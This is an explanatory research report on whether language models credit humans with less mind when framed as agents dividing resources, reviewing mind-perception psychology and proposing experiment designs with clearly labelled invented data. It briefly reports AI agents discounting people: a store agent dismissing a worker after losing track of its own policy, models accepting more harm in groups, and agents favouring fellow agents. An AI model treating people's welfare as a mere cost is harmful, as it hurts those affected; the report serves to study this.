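# Whether language models attribute less mind to humans when they act as agents among other agents

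## What it means to attribute a mind, and to act as an agent among agents

Mind attribution means crediting someone or something with mental capacities such as feeling, planning or remembering. Psychologists measure it by asking people questions such as how much pain a stranger can feel or how well a robot can plan. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer the same questions. Companies also run these models as agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision and often work alongside other AI agents. Social psychology and AI safety are equally relevant to whether a model credits humans with less mind in that role than when it talks with a person, and whether people fare worse as a result.

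A language model could encounter a courier whose pay is nine days late in two different settings. In the first, it is the company's help assistant, and the courier writes to ask where the money is. A decent reply will probably acknowledge that the delay is stressful and that rent may be due. In the second, the same model is one of four agents that divide the company's remaining cash at the end of the month. One of the other agents argues for paying the server bill, another for advertising, and the third for restocking. The courier appears as a dated, unpaid invoice in a table, and the model has to decide whether the invoice can wait two more weeks.

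The courier is the same in both cases, but the picture of the courier behind the model's output could differ. It could be of someone who worries, remembers the last broken promise and plans around payday, or of a cost with a due date. The situations also differ in other ways. The courier reads the assistant's reply but will never see the budget discussion, and replying to a worried person requires tact, while budgeting requires arithmetic. A model that leaves out the courier's worry when it allocates cash may just be producing the kind of text found in budget meetings. Much of the difficulty of the subject lies in telling whether the model has a thinner picture of the courier or has only changed register.

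The example is invented, but similar shops exist. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the stores and cafés of the startup Andon Labs, where a lead agent directs sub-agents for procurement, customer communications and logistics. At the San Francisco store, an agent called Luna hired two full-time workers. Luna cannot withhold their wages, because Andon Labs employs them directly and guarantees their pay, but its decisions can still lead to someone losing their job. It later dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, although, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, Luna had lost track of its own attendance policy until Andon Labs stepped in.

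### Models, personas and agents

A language model is a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text to predict how a text continues. It writes by repeatedly taking the text so far and producing the next fragment. Developers train it further so that the continuation reads like a helpful assistant's reply. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a model learns in early training to simulate many characters, or personas, and that later training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this account, a user who chats with an AI is dealing with something like a character in a story that the model generates.

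The system prompt is text that a company places before the conversation, usually hidden from the user. It can give the model a name, a task and a description of who else is present. Rewriting it doesn't change what the model learned in training, but it may change which character the model simulates. If so, a prompt that introduces the model as a member of a budget team could produce a persona that views couriers differently than a help-desk persona does. The persona account doesn't predict the direction of the difference, because office correspondence and fiction contain both callous and considerate finance managers.

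*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent as a system that can plan to achieve goals, adapt as it works through tasks with many steps, and act on its environment with little or no human oversight, for example by creating files or delegating tasks to other agents. The same model can power a help assistant in one product and an agent in another. "Agent framing" here means instructions or surroundings that present the model as an agent acting alongside other AI agents, rather than as an assistant answering a person. It may be one sentence in a system prompt or a working system with tools and a stream of messages from other models. The word "agency" has a separate meaning in ratings of minds, where it is the capacity to plan, control oneself and act. Psychologists set it beside "experience", the capacity to feel.

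As a model processes text, each of its layers computes long lists of numbers, called activations, which change with every word of the input. Researchers can record these activations and look for patterns that correlate with a property of the text or of the model's behaviour. Anthropic's *Persona vectors*, for example, identifies patterns of activity that control a model's character traits. In principle, the same approach could show whether the courier in the table and the courier in the chat produce different patterns of activations.

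### Reading a mind and crediting one

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what someone believes, wants or intends, and so to predict what they will do. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) describe the classic test in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*. Sally leaves a sandwich on the table and goes out, and Anne moves it under the couch. Anyone who expects Sally to look for it on the table has kept track of her false belief. Mind attribution, by contrast, is how much capacity to think and feel someone judges Sally to have.

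The budget agent could be very good at the Sally task. It might predict that the courier will believe a promise of payment by Friday and will keep accepting jobs until a second promise fails, and it might use those predictions to pick the courier as the creditor who can wait. None of that requires it to register that waiting hurts. (Giving the hurt any weight is a further step again. A fraudster may know perfectly well that the victim suffers and not care.)

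Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs*, found that attributing minds and theory-of-mind ability are separable in three small language models. They compared each model with a version in which they had disabled much of the effect of its safety training. On a scale from 0 to 10, the altered models' ratings of mind were higher by about 2.3 points for chatbots, 2.1 for technology such as robots and 1.6 for animals. Scores on three theory-of-mind tests did not change significantly. In the activations of one model, training had made the pattern for attributing mind to non-humans opposed to the pattern for safety, while the pattern for theory of mind stayed largely unrelated to safety.

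The models kept their theory of mind despite a large change in how much mind they attributed to robots and cheetahs. Their ratings of human minds rose by only 0.7 points, at the edge of statistical significance, so the result is evidence about human targets only by analogy. It is a reasonable guess that the models would also keep their theory of mind after an equally large change in their ratings of people.

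In people, the ability to reason about minds is more closely linked to attributing them, but that ability may also be needed to see others as less human. *A Process Account of Dehumanization* (Vaes, Dapor and colleagues, 2026) reviews two studies of children aged three to six, whom the researchers had sorted into arbitrary groups. Only children with some grasp of other people's beliefs rated the other group as less human than their own. Vaes and colleagues propose that an observer must detect a mind before deciding how much capacity to grant it. Recordings of adults' brain activity fit this account. A response about 170 milliseconds after a face appeared differed between human and doll-like faces, regardless of which group the faces belonged to. Group membership affected a later response in almost all of the studies. If any of this carries over to language models, a high score on theory-of-mind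 tests does not show how much mind a model attributes to others.

Empathy also differs from attributing a mind. *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (2026) distinguishes cognitive empathy, which is understanding another's emotional state and taking their perspective, from affective empathy, which is sharing that state. Cognitive empathy overlaps with theory of mind, but affective empathy involves more than attributing a mental state. For example, a surgeon can fully accept that a patient feels pain without feeling any of it.

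Dislike is harder to separate from dehumanization. Vaes and colleagues point out that observers also dehumanize people they like, such as sexualized women, and that the children in the two studies liked the other group less before they rated it as less human. Critics reply that questionnaires on humanness mostly list admirable traits, so a low score may simply record disapproval. *Attribution of undesirable character traits, rather than trait-based dehumanization, predicts punishment decisions* states that objection in its title. The dispute matters for models because developers train them to be polite. An agent that never writes an unkind word about couriers could still rate them low on the capacity to suffer, and a measure of hostility would not detect this.

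### Likened to animals, likened to machines

Dehumanization is seeing people as less than fully human, or as not human at all. One milder form, infrahumanization, is attributing to another group fewer of the emotions thought to be unique to humans. In *Dehumanization* (2006), the psychologist Nick Haslam argued that the word covers denying people two different sets of traits, because "human" has two meanings. It can refer to what sets people apart from animals, such as self-control, refinement, moral sense and higher reasoning. It can also refer to the core traits typical of people, such as emotion, warmth, curiosity and a will of their own. In three studies, people rated how well personality traits fit each meaning, and the two sets of ratings were either unrelated or negatively related.

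Haslam distinguishes two forms of dehumanization. In the animalistic form, people are seen as lacking the qualities that separate humans from animals, so they seem coarse and driven by appetite. Haslam finds its clearest cases in ethnic hatred, where it comes with disgust and contempt. In the mechanistic form, people are seen as lacking emotion, warmth and individual will, so they seem inert, cold and interchangeable, like objects or automata. This form occurs in medicine and technology, and it comes with indifference. Ordinary stereotypes also fall into these two kinds. In an experiment on implicit associations, participants linked artists more readily with animals and businesspeople more readily with automata.

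The courier in the budget table is more likely to face mechanistic dehumanization. Haslam connects this form with standardization, efficiency and the lack of any felt social relationship, and it doesn't require conflict or a sharp line between "us" and "them". A prompt that asks several agents to allocate cash creates most of those conditions and gives no reason for disgust. In *Dehumanization in organizational settings*, Christoff (2014) also considers the mechanistic form more likely in organizations, and observes that employers who tell staff to suppress empathy and get the job done also tell them which kind of thinking counts. All this evidence comes from people. A language model may have learned the same association between budgets and indifference from human writing, but that hypothesis needs to be tested.

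Machine-like language about people is not enough to show that an agent attributes less mind to them. Capraro (2026), in *LLMorphism*, distinguishes mechanomorphism (describing humans in machine terms) from dehumanization (denying their humanness) and objectification (treating them as tools). An agent could call a courier a "delivery resource" out of workplace habit and still put the courier's wages first.

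### Answers, choices and activations

"The model attributes less mind to humans" can mean three different things. It can mean that, when asked how much a courier can suffer, the model gives a lower rating when framed as an agent than when framed as an assistant. It can also mean that the model, without being asked about minds, lets the courier wait longer, as one would expect if the courier's distress counted for less. Some philosophers would call such treatment dehumanizing whatever its cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a harms-based approach, on which to dehumanize people is to treat them in a way that harms or diminishes their humanity. Finally, it can mean that the activation patterns that normally appear when the model processes text about a person with feelings are weaker when it processes the courier's invoice.

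Evidence for one claim does not establish the others. Training can teach a model to give respectful ratings without changing how it divides money. Hu and colleagues cite a comparable gap from 2023, when GPT-4 and PaLM 2 could track characters' beliefs in social scenarios but struggled to use them to choose suitable actions. Those models are long out of date, but the gap between answering and acting is still worth checking for. A harsh choice may reflect an empty bank account rather than any view of couriers. Activations can also contain information that never affects the output.

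None of the three claims requires the model to have a mind. A credit-scoring formula can give one applicant's income less weight than another's without forming a mental picture of either person. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that readers may take active verbs to presuppose an agent that acts intentionally. "Attributes" is such a verb, but here it is shorthand for a measurable difference in ratings, decisions or activations.

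### From framing to allocation

The worry about the courier is that agent framing makes a model attribute less mind to humans, and that this leads the model to give them less when it divides resources. Each step needs its own evidence, and so does the claim that agent framing changes how the model divides resources by lowering attribution. An agent with a spending target might delay the courier's pay because of the target alone, while attributing as much mind to the courier as the assistant does.

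Researchers have mostly studied these links one at a time, and no published study appears to follow a language model through the whole chain. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) tested six models on moral dilemmas, alone and in discussion groups of two or three, and found that they were more willing in groups to accept harm to one person to benefit others. It did not measure how much mind the models attributed to the person harmed. *AI induced dehumanization* comes closest to covering the full chain, but in human observers. It proposes that people who see more social and emotional capability in AI systems come to see less humanness in other people, and then treat them worse.

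*When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) is the study of models that comes closest to testing this question. AI agents in arbitrary groups divided points between recipients. They favoured their own group when the other group also consisted of agents, but not when the prompt described the other group as entirely human. The bias could return when the agents were unsure whether the humans were real. Every allocator was an agent, so the experiment compares human recipients with AI recipients but does not compare agents with assistants. Wang and colleagues explain the equal treatment of humans by a norm that the models learned in training. However, they did not measure how much the agents thought the humans could feel or plan, and attributing more mind to humans would have produced the same allocations.

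## Ratings of agency and experience

Psychologists already had a way to measure what Wang and colleagues left out. In *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) had visitors to a website compare the minds of people, animals, a robot and God. Researchers have since asked language models versions of the same questions.

### Thirteen characters and two dimensions

The website showed a photograph and a short description of each of 13 characters. Seven were living humans: a seven-week-old fetus, a five-month-old baby, a five-year-old girl, a woman, a man, a man in a persistent vegetative state, and the respondent. The others were a frog, a family dog, a wild chimpanzee, a dead woman, God, and a sociable robot named Kismet.

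Each survey covered one of 18 mental capacities, such as feeling pain or making plans. Respondents compared all 78 pairs of the 13 characters, marking on a five-point scale which character had more of the capacity, with "both equally" in the middle. Some people took several surveys, so the 2,399 completed surveys came from 2,040 respondents.

For each capacity, Gray and colleagues averaged each character's 12 comparisons over all respondents. Characters that scored high on hunger also tended to score high on fear and pain, and those that scored high on self-control tended to score high on memory and a sense of right and wrong. Principal components analysis, a method that replaces many correlated measurements with a few underlying dimensions, reduced the 18 capacities to two. They named these experience, which covered 11 capacities and accounted for 88% of the variation, and agency, which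 covered seven and accounted for 8%.

The supplement by Gray and colleagues gives scores, up to a maximum of 1, for how closely each capacity follows each dimension. Hunger scores 0.97 on experience and 0.15 on agency, and self-control has almost the reverse scores. But consciousness scores 0.71 on experience and 0.69 on agency, and thought scores 0.68 and 0.73, so some of the most important capacities belong about equally to both dimensions.

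Gray and colleagues rescaled the characters' scores to run from 0 to 1. Metzgar's slides on work in progress at Princeton, *Attributions of Mind to Humans and AI*, list a score for every character. The values below are best read as approximate.

| Character | Experience | Agency |
|---|---|---|
| Adult woman | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Adult man | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Five-year-old girl | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Five-month-old baby | 0.71 | 0.17 |
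| Chimpanzee | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| Dog | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| God | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Robot | 0.13 | 0.22 |

Respondents saw the baby as able to feel a great deal and plan very little, and God as the opposite. Sources disagree about the robot's agency. Metzgar puts it below the dog, but *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) places the same robot between the chimpanzee and the five-year-old. *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026) also gives a robot moderate agency, so Metzgar's number is probably too low. All three report that people credited it with very little experience.

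In *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017) call it premature to conclude that people divide mental life into agency and experience, because these two dimensions may instead describe how people tell different kinds of beings apart. Their own work points to three groups of capacities, which they call body, heart and mind. The objection matters for agent framing, which concerns a change in how a model rates one kind of being. Such a change need not follow the dimensions that distinguish a frog from a woman. For example, it could lower a courier's rating for fear but not for hunger, although both count as experience.

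### The link to moral treatment

Six further surveys asked about the characters' moral standing and appeal. One asked respondents which of two characters would be more painful to harm if they had to harm one. Across the 13 characters, the answers correlated at 0.85 with experience and 0.26 with agency. Another asked which of two characters deserved punishment more if both had caused a person's death. These answers correlated at 0.22 with experience and 0.82 with agency. The other four judgments (liking a character, saving it from destruction, making it happy and believing it has a soul) correlated with both dimensions, at 0.38 to 0.72.

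Gray and colleagues connect this pattern with an old distinction in ethics between moral agents, who can do right or wrong, and moral patients, who can be treated rightly or wrongly. The budget agent from the previous section has to decide whether a courier can wait for money, which makes the courier a moral patient and experience the more relevant rating. Similarly, when Ladak and colleagues had 975 Americans rate AI systems, perceived experience had more than twice the effect of perceived agency on how much moral concern participants thought a system deserved.

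Despite their size, these correlations don't show that someone who sees slightly less feeling in one adult than in another will treat that adult worse. They rest on 13 characters as different as a frog and God, so they mostly show that people would rather harm a frog than a girl.

### When a language model gives the ratings

The largest set of model ratings comes from the 2026 preprint *Machine Theory of Mind*. It pairs each of 16 targets with each of 65 mental capacities to make 1,040 statements, and reports 178 ratings of each statement on a scale from 0 to 7, or 185,120 ratings in total. The targets include an adult, a newborn, a coma patient, a rabbit, a computer, God, a zombie, Belgium and Coca-Cola. The capacities come from Gray and colleagues and from later work by the psychologist Bertram Malle.

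The overall structure resembled the human one, but capacities that people distinguish received more similar ratings, and the contrasts between groups of capacities were weaker. Some capacities were also grouped differently, especially those related to emotion, morality and dealing with the physical world. According to the supplement to *Machine Theory of Mind*, the strongest component accounted for 57% of the variation, the next for 15% and the third for 7%. These shares can't be compared with the 88% and 8% from 2007, because the questions and targets differ.

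Human targets scored on average only 0.13 points higher than animals. A newborn and a coma patient probably pulled the human average down, since many of the 65 items concern reasoning, memory and moral judgment. The small gap is therefore little evidence of how the ratings would separate a healthy adult from a rabbit.

*Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* found a related tendency in other questionnaires, where models reproduced but exaggerated the correlations between psychological scales that researchers find in people. If a model links feeling and planning more closely than people do, anything that lowers its ratings of feeling may also lower its ratings of planning. It would then be hard to tell whether agent framing had affected ratings of experience in particular.

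The repeated answers also varied widely. They covered the whole scale, from 0 to 7, for 31% of the statements, and the typical standard deviation for one statement was about 1.7 points. With this much variation, even 178 answers under each of two framings would reliably detect only shifts of about a third of a point or more on a single question. Averaging over many questions helps detect smaller shifts, as does choosing questions that the model answers consistently.

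Metzgar repeated the 2007 survey with a base model, one without the further training that produces an assistant. The two factors did not separate cleanly into experience and agency. The first drew on hunger, rage, joy, pride and embarrassment, but also on recognizing others' emotions, which people had grouped with agency. The second drew on planning, morality and self-control, along with some of the more complex experience items. The first factor's ranking of the characters matched neither human ranking. The second's matched the human ranking for experience (a correlation of 0.72) better than the one for agency (0.50, not statistically significant), even though its contents resembled agency.

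That result counts against using the 2007 dimensions unchanged, though it may not be final. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* found an organized internal structure for psychological scales in large models trained to follow instructions, as deployed agents are, but none in base models. Until someone repeats the survey with a deployed agent, it is safer to report ratings for each capacity separately than to assume that they combine into two human-like scores.

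### Ratings that move and ratings that stay

Kim and colleagues' experiment, which weakened the effect of safety training, is the best evidence on how far ratings can move in trained models. They tested Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and Gemma 2 with 2 billion and 9 billion. The models answered an adapted form of the Individual Differences in Anthropomorphism Questionnaire, which measures how readily someone sees minds in non-human things. One question is "To what extent does a cheetah experience emotions?" The adapted form had five questions each on technology, animals and natural things such as mountains, plus three on chatbots. Each model answered every question 100 times before the change and 100 times after.

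An online panel of 500 US residents had answered the same questions in May and June 2023. On a scale from 0 to 10, people gave animals an average of 6.25, chatbots 2.57, natural things 2.36 and technology 1.86. The unaltered models came close to these averages except for animals, which they rated at 4.04. These figures come from *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, a follow-up by Kim, Street and colleagues (2026). The paper also gives the wording of three questions about whether humans have minds of their own, have intentions and experience emotions. The panel did not answer those three, so there is no human benchmark for ratings of humans, which matter most to this report.

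The altered models rated natural things 2.3 points higher, with similar increases for chatbots and technology, but rated humans only 0.74 points higher (p = 0.050). This p-value accounts for the fact that answers by the same model to the same question tend to be alike, and that three models and three questions make only nine combinations. It is a better guide than treating all 1,792 answers as independent, which would make the rise for humans clearly significant. In the follow-up, the rise for humans was 0.57 points and not significant.

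Ratings of humans were only slightly more stable than the others, relative to how far each could rise. The models in the follow-up already rated humans at 7.0, which left room for a rise of 3 points, while ratings of chatbots could rise by 7.6. Ratings of humans rose by 19% of the available room, those of technology by 22%, and those of animals, chatbots and natural things by 26 or 27%.

Another intervention in the follow-up gives stronger evidence that the models' ratings of humans are stable. Pushing the models' activations towards claims of being conscious raised ratings of technology from 1.9 to 6.8 and of natural things from 2.3 to 7.0, while ratings of humans stayed at 7.1. However, the models then rated cars, mountains and people almost alike, which could reflect either a change in how they attribute minds or a tendency to answer "about 7" to everything.

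The result on theory of mind is firmer. Accuracy rose by 2.4 percentage points on one test and 0.8 on another, and fell by 4.2 on a third. The fall was fairly close to statistical significance (p = 0.063), but it did not recur when the models answered without reasoning first, or in the follow-up. Kim and colleagues add that the models they had at the start of the project did get worse at theory of mind when claims of consciousness were suppressed, and that this changed with each new release. The separation may therefore be specific to particular models.

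None of these experiments used agent framing, but they suggest caution about a negative result. If directly changing a model's internal workings barely moves its rating of "humans", then a system prompt that leaves that rating unchanged is weak evidence that nothing else has changed.

### Asking the same questions of an agent

In the basic experiment, the same model answers the same questions under two system prompts. One presents it as an assistant that helps the company's couriers, and the other as one of four agents that divide the company's cash. The measurement is the difference between the two ratings of the same person. Separate ratings for experience and agency could also show which of Haslam's two forms of dehumanization the model exhibits. A model that likens couriers to machines should rate them lower mainly on feeling, and one that likens them to animals should rate them lower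 mainly on self-control and moral sense.

The 2007 survey needs some changes before it can serve this purpose. One of its 13 characters is "you", which means another adult human when a person takes the survey and an AI when a model does. If researchers rescaled the scores from 0 to 1 separately for each prompt, the top character would score 1 both times, and this could hide a fall in all the characters' scores. Gray and colleagues avoided a similar problem when they compared groups of respondents, such as men and women, by scoring every group with the coefficients from the full sample, and researchers can do the same with the two prompts.

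Control questions are also necessary, because a prompt about budgets could make a model give lower ratings for everything. In their analysis of activations, Kim and colleagues included nonmental questions about the same targets, such as how durable a robot is. For a courier, the control question might be how long a shift is. If that rating falls as far as the rating for worry, the prompt has changed how the model uses the scale.

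The hardest problem with these ratings is that humans already score near the top of the scale, which can hide a fall. Adults scored above 0.9 on both agency and experience in the 2007 survey. When Ladak and colleagues asked for direct ratings from 0 to 100, an adult human received 93.7 for agency and 96.9 for experience. A model could attribute less feeling to people and still answer 10 out of 10, because the top answer covers a wide range of views and the answer to "Can humans feel pain?" is common knowledge.

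The three small models of Kim and colleagues gave humans average ratings between 6.6 and 7.7, below the ceiling. Larger current models may rate humans at the ceiling, which is something to check before the experiment. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) studied how earlier scores influence models that grade answers, and tested whether the shifts in their grades depended on how close the original grades were to the top of the scale. It found no such dependence after adjusting for other factors, and when the original grades were away from the ceiling, 50 of 60 shifts were still downward. A similar analysis after the experiment would show whether agent framing changes ratings in the middle of the scale when those near the top stay the same.

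### Ways around the ceiling

Forced choices avoid the ceiling effect of a rating scale. The model must choose which of two targets can feel more worry, with no ties allowed, so a general tendency to give lower numbers doesn't affect the result. But a choice between a woman and a frog is so easy that the answer will be the same under any prompt, and the question can't show whether the prompt has an effect. The pairs therefore have to be close, such as a courier and an accountant.

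Choices also show only relative standing. In the 2007 survey, respondents with a stronger belief in an afterlife rated the woman, the man, the chimpanzee and the dog lower in agency, and God higher. They may have attributed less agency to the people and animals, or they may have attributed so much to God that the others were rated lower by comparison. Agent framing creates the same ambiguity, because a model that started to see more mind in its fellow agents would appear to see less in humans, even if its view of humans had not changed.

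The choice must also be about minds, not about whom to help. *Speciesism in AI* (2025) found that models expressed fairly weak speciesist attitudes on a rating scale, but when models had to choose whom to save, they favoured humans over animals even more strongly than human adults did. The study notes that this preference need not be speciesist, since it may rest on assumptions about cognitive capacities. A rescue choice reflects both how much mind a model attributes and how much it values that mind, and the ratings are meant to separate the two.

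Graded capacities are those that healthy adults have to different degrees. Nearly everyone would say that an adult can remember things, but people could disagree about how well a courier would remember a promise from six months ago. Other examples are sensitivity to small slights, the ability to plan a year ahead, and complex emotions such as remorse. Ratings of these capacities should fall near the middle of the scale, where they can move up or down. But they depend on personality and circumstances as well as on mind. A model might rate a courier as less sensitive because the prompt suggested someone tough, which is not dehumanization.

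Naming a specific person brings the question closer to the decision an agent faces. A question about "humans" draws on general knowledge about the species, while a courier with an unpaid invoice is someone the budget agent could shortchange. Naming someone is not enough by itself, because the adults in the 2007 survey were already specific people and still scored above 0.9. They were Sharon Harvey, 38, who worked at an advertising agency, and Todd Billingsly, a 30-year-old accountant. Names also suggest gender and ethnicity, so every name has to appear equally often under both prompts.

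The last remedy changes how researchers read the answer and leaves the question alone. Before a model writes a rating, it assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, including each number on the scale. Multiplying every number by its probability and adding up the results gives an average rating:

average rating = 0 × p(0) + 1 × p(1) + … + 10 × p(10)

Here p(10) is the probability of answering 10, rescaled so that the probabilities of the eleven answers add up to 1. Kim and colleagues used this method in their follow-up. Its advantages, according to *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), are that the result doesn't vary from one run to the next and isn't confined to whole numbers. *Judging It, Washing It* (2025) had a model score companies' climate disclosures. Weighting by probability distinguished companies on a list of top performers from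 other companies better than single answers did.

Not every provider reveals these probabilities. Where they were hidden, *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) used ten sampled answers instead. If a model reasons before it answers, its written reasoning may already determine the rating, and the probabilities will then show false certainty. Averaging over many separate runs addresses this problem.

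The most promising design combines these methods. Asking about specific people and graded capacities keeps ratings from clustering at the top of the scale, and token probabilities reveal small shifts. Forced choices work best as a cross-check, because they are unaffected by changes in how a model uses the scale but cannot show whether it now attributes less mind to humans or more to AIs.

### A worked example

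All the numbers in this example are invented. A model answers five questions under the assistant prompt and again under the agent prompt.

| Question (invented data) | Assistant | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| How much can humans worry? Most likely answer, 0–10 | 10 | 10 |
| The same question, average rating | 9.75 | 9.45 |
| How much can a small slight hurt this courier? Average rating | 7.1 | 5.9 |
| How long are this courier's shifts? Average rating | 6.0 | 5.9 |
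| Who can worry more, this courier or the scheduling software? Probability of "courier" | 0.99 | 0.97 |

The model's average answer to the opening question is 0.3 points lower when it acts as an agent than when it acts as an assistant. Its most likely answer is 10 in both roles, so a researcher who recorded only that answer would see no effect. As an assistant, the model gives 10 a probability of 0.80, 9 a probability of 0.15 and 8 a probability of 0.05, for an average of 9.75. As an agent, it gives the same three answers probabilities of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15, for an average of 9.45.

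If the provider hid the probabilities, ten sampled answers per prompt would be too few to detect this shift. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would vary by chance, would be about 0.29 points, as large as the shift. With 100 answers per prompt, the standard error would drop to 0.09.

The rating for the question about the slight falls by 1.2 points, four times as much, because the ratings start in the middle of the scale. The rating for shift length falls by only 0.1, so a general preference for lower numbers cannot explain most of the difference. The odds of choosing the courier over the software drop from 99:1 to about 32:1, although the choice appears almost unchanged. This drop could equally reflect a lower view of the courier or a higher view of the software.

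A fall of 1.2 points would not prove that the model attributes less mind to humans in particular, because the budget prompt might make it attribute less feeling in general. Repeating the question about slights with a dog as the target, under both prompts, would help settle this. If the dog's rating also fell by 1.2 points, the model would still be attributing less feeling to the courier, but the drop would not be specific to humans.

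## Secondary emotions and the intensity of feeling

Most people would say a dog can feel fear and joy, but few would say it can feel remorse or nostalgia. Similarly, someone could agree that couriers feel a great deal and still think their inner life is simpler than an accountant's. Infrahumanization theory concerns judgments of this kind, which broad ratings of agency and experience can miss. Psychologists have tested the theory on people for more than twenty years and now disagree about whether it describes anything beyond ordinary favouritism. The dispute matters for language models because measuring infrahumanization in an agent requires a list of emotions, and the result can depend on which emotions are on it.

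### Which emotions seem human

Leyens, Paladino and colleagues (2000), in *The emotional side of prejudice*, started from the familiar observations that people favour their own group and that they explain differences between groups by supposing each has an underlying nature, or essence. Leyens and colleagues inferred that people would see their own group's essence as superior, and so as more fully human.

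Testing this required a marker of humanness. *Emotional prejudice can lead to infra-humanisation* (Demoulin, Rodriguez Torres and colleagues, 2004) describes how students in Belgium and Tenerife listed the features that define human nature. They named intelligence most often, then what French speakers call *sentiments*, then language. French distinguishes *sentiments*, which only humans have, from *émotions*, which humans share with animals. English lacks such a pair of words, so psychologists call *sentiments* secondary emotions and *émotions* primary emotions.

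Emotions were more practical to study than intelligence. A low-status group can claim deeper feelings than a high-status one, but it can hardly claim to be more intelligent. People also know that calling another group stupid is offensive, but few would notice that they had not attributed nostalgia to it.

Ordinary people sort emotions into primary and secondary by rating how unique each one is to humans. In a study in three countries and four languages, typical primary emotions included surprise, anger, pain, pleasure and fear, and typical secondary emotions included hope, guilt, shame, love and tenderness. Participants also thought that secondary emotions were less visible and less intense, appeared later in life, and had more to do with morality and thought.

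*Psychological essentialism and the differential attribution of uniquely human emotions* (Leyens, Rodriguez-Perez and colleagues, 2001) reports the best-known experiment. People from the Canary Islands and mainland Spain received a list of 26 words that mixed primary and secondary emotions with other traits. Half the participants picked about 12 words typical of their own group (the ingroup), and half did the same for the other group (the outgroup). Both Canarians and mainlanders attributed more secondary emotions to the ingroup than to the outgroup, although mainlanders had higher status, and both attributed primary emotions equally to the two groups.

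For the theory to be right, this pattern must hold for unpleasant emotions too. If islanders claimed only hope and love for themselves, they might just be saying that islanders are nice. Claiming more guilt and shame as well looks less like flattery, and it makes sense if those emotions are signs of being fully human. The 2001 experiment found the effect for both pleasant and unpleasant secondary emotions.

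### Putting the prediction into a number

The theory predicts a larger difference between the groups for secondary emotions than for primary ones. One index expresses this:

index = (secondary emotions, ingroup − outgroup) − (primary emotions, ingroup − outgroup)

Suppose warehouse workers rate how strongly warehouse workers and couriers feel each of eight emotions, on a scale from 0 to 100. All the numbers are invented.

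| Emotions (invented data) | Warehouse workers | Couriers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hope, nostalgia | 70 | 60 | 10 |
| Regret, melancholy | 58 | 50 | 8 |
| Happiness, surprise | 72 | 68 | 4 |
| Fear, sadness | 60 | 60 | 0 |

The average difference is 9 points for the four secondary emotions and 2 points for the four primary ones, so the index is 7. Subtracting the primary difference distinguishes infrahumanization from the belief that couriers feel less of everything. If the workers also rated couriers 9 points lower on happiness, surprise, fear and sadness, the index would be 0, even though that broader belief might be worse for couriers.

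### Unpleasant is not the same as unkind

Leyens and colleagues wrote in 2001 that their result "would lose its interest and originality" if it reflected a mere positivity effect. Enock, Tipper and Over (2021) argued in *Intergroup preference, not dehumanization, explains social biases in emotion attribution* that favouritism explained it. Regret and remorse are unpleasant to feel but reflect well on the person who feels them, so attributing more remorse to the ingroup still favours the ingroup. Earlier researchers had balanced their lists of emotions for pleasantness but not for what Enock and colleagues call sociality, which is how kind a person who regularly feels the emotion is likely to be.

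Enock and colleagues first had 60 people rate 54 emotion words from 0 to 100 on human uniqueness, pleasantness and sociality. Remorse scored 34 for pleasantness but a near-neutral 53 for sociality, while arrogance scored 24 for pleasantness and 21 for sociality. The classification of emotions as secondary also proved unstable. Love and tenderness, which Demoulin and colleagues list as typical secondary emotions, were rated close to the point where humans and animals share an emotion equally.

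Thirteen preregistered experiments followed, each with 130 participants (1,690 in total). In the first six, participants rated how strongly an ingroup and an outgroup feel 16 emotions. In one of these, Christians rated Christians and Muslims. In the other five, the outgroups were criminals, child molesters, opponents of vaccination, people who ignored social distancing rules during the COVID-19 pandemic, and climate change deniers, each compared with a matching ingroup. The uniquely human emotions, such as hope and remorse, came from earlier research.

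The next six experiments used the same groups but replaced disillusion, regret, melancholy and remorse with arrogance, schadenfreude, contempt and scorn. The two sets were almost equally unpleasant, at 29 and 28 on average, but differed in sociality, at 48 and 27. For the emotions shared with animals, the experiments replaced fear, loneliness, sadness and nervousness with hostility, irritation, anger and disgust.

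In all six contexts, participants rated the outgroup lower on positive uniquely human emotions and higher on negative ones. Christians rated Muslims 5.9 points lower than fellow Christians on nostalgia, optimism, humility and hope, but 7.6 points higher on arrogance, schadenfreude, contempt and scorn. This pattern does not fit the idea that outgroups seem less human, which predicts lower ratings on both sets of emotions.

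The means that Enock and colleagues published are enough to calculate the index for every context. The classic list balances pleasant and unpleasant emotions, and the revised list balances kind and unkind ones.

| Outgroup | Index, classic list | Index, revised list |
|---|---|---|
| Muslims | 3.5 | −0.8 |
| Criminals | −3.0 | 1.0 |
| Child molesters | 4.9 | −5.8 |
| Opponents of vaccination | 4.3 | 0.4 |
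| People who ignored distancing rules | −8.8 | −9.4 |
| Climate change deniers | 2.2 | −14.1 |
| An arbitrary group | not tested | −1.5 |

With the classic list, the index is positive in four of the six contexts, as the theory predicts. With the revised list, it is never significantly positive and is significantly negative in three.

The last row comes from the thirteenth experiment, which removed the influence of stereotypes and old grievances. Participants estimated numbers of dots and then learned that they were "spatial-estimators" or "object-estimators", labels the researchers assigned regardless of their answers. They still attributed more of the kind emotions to their own group and more arrogance and contempt to the other group.

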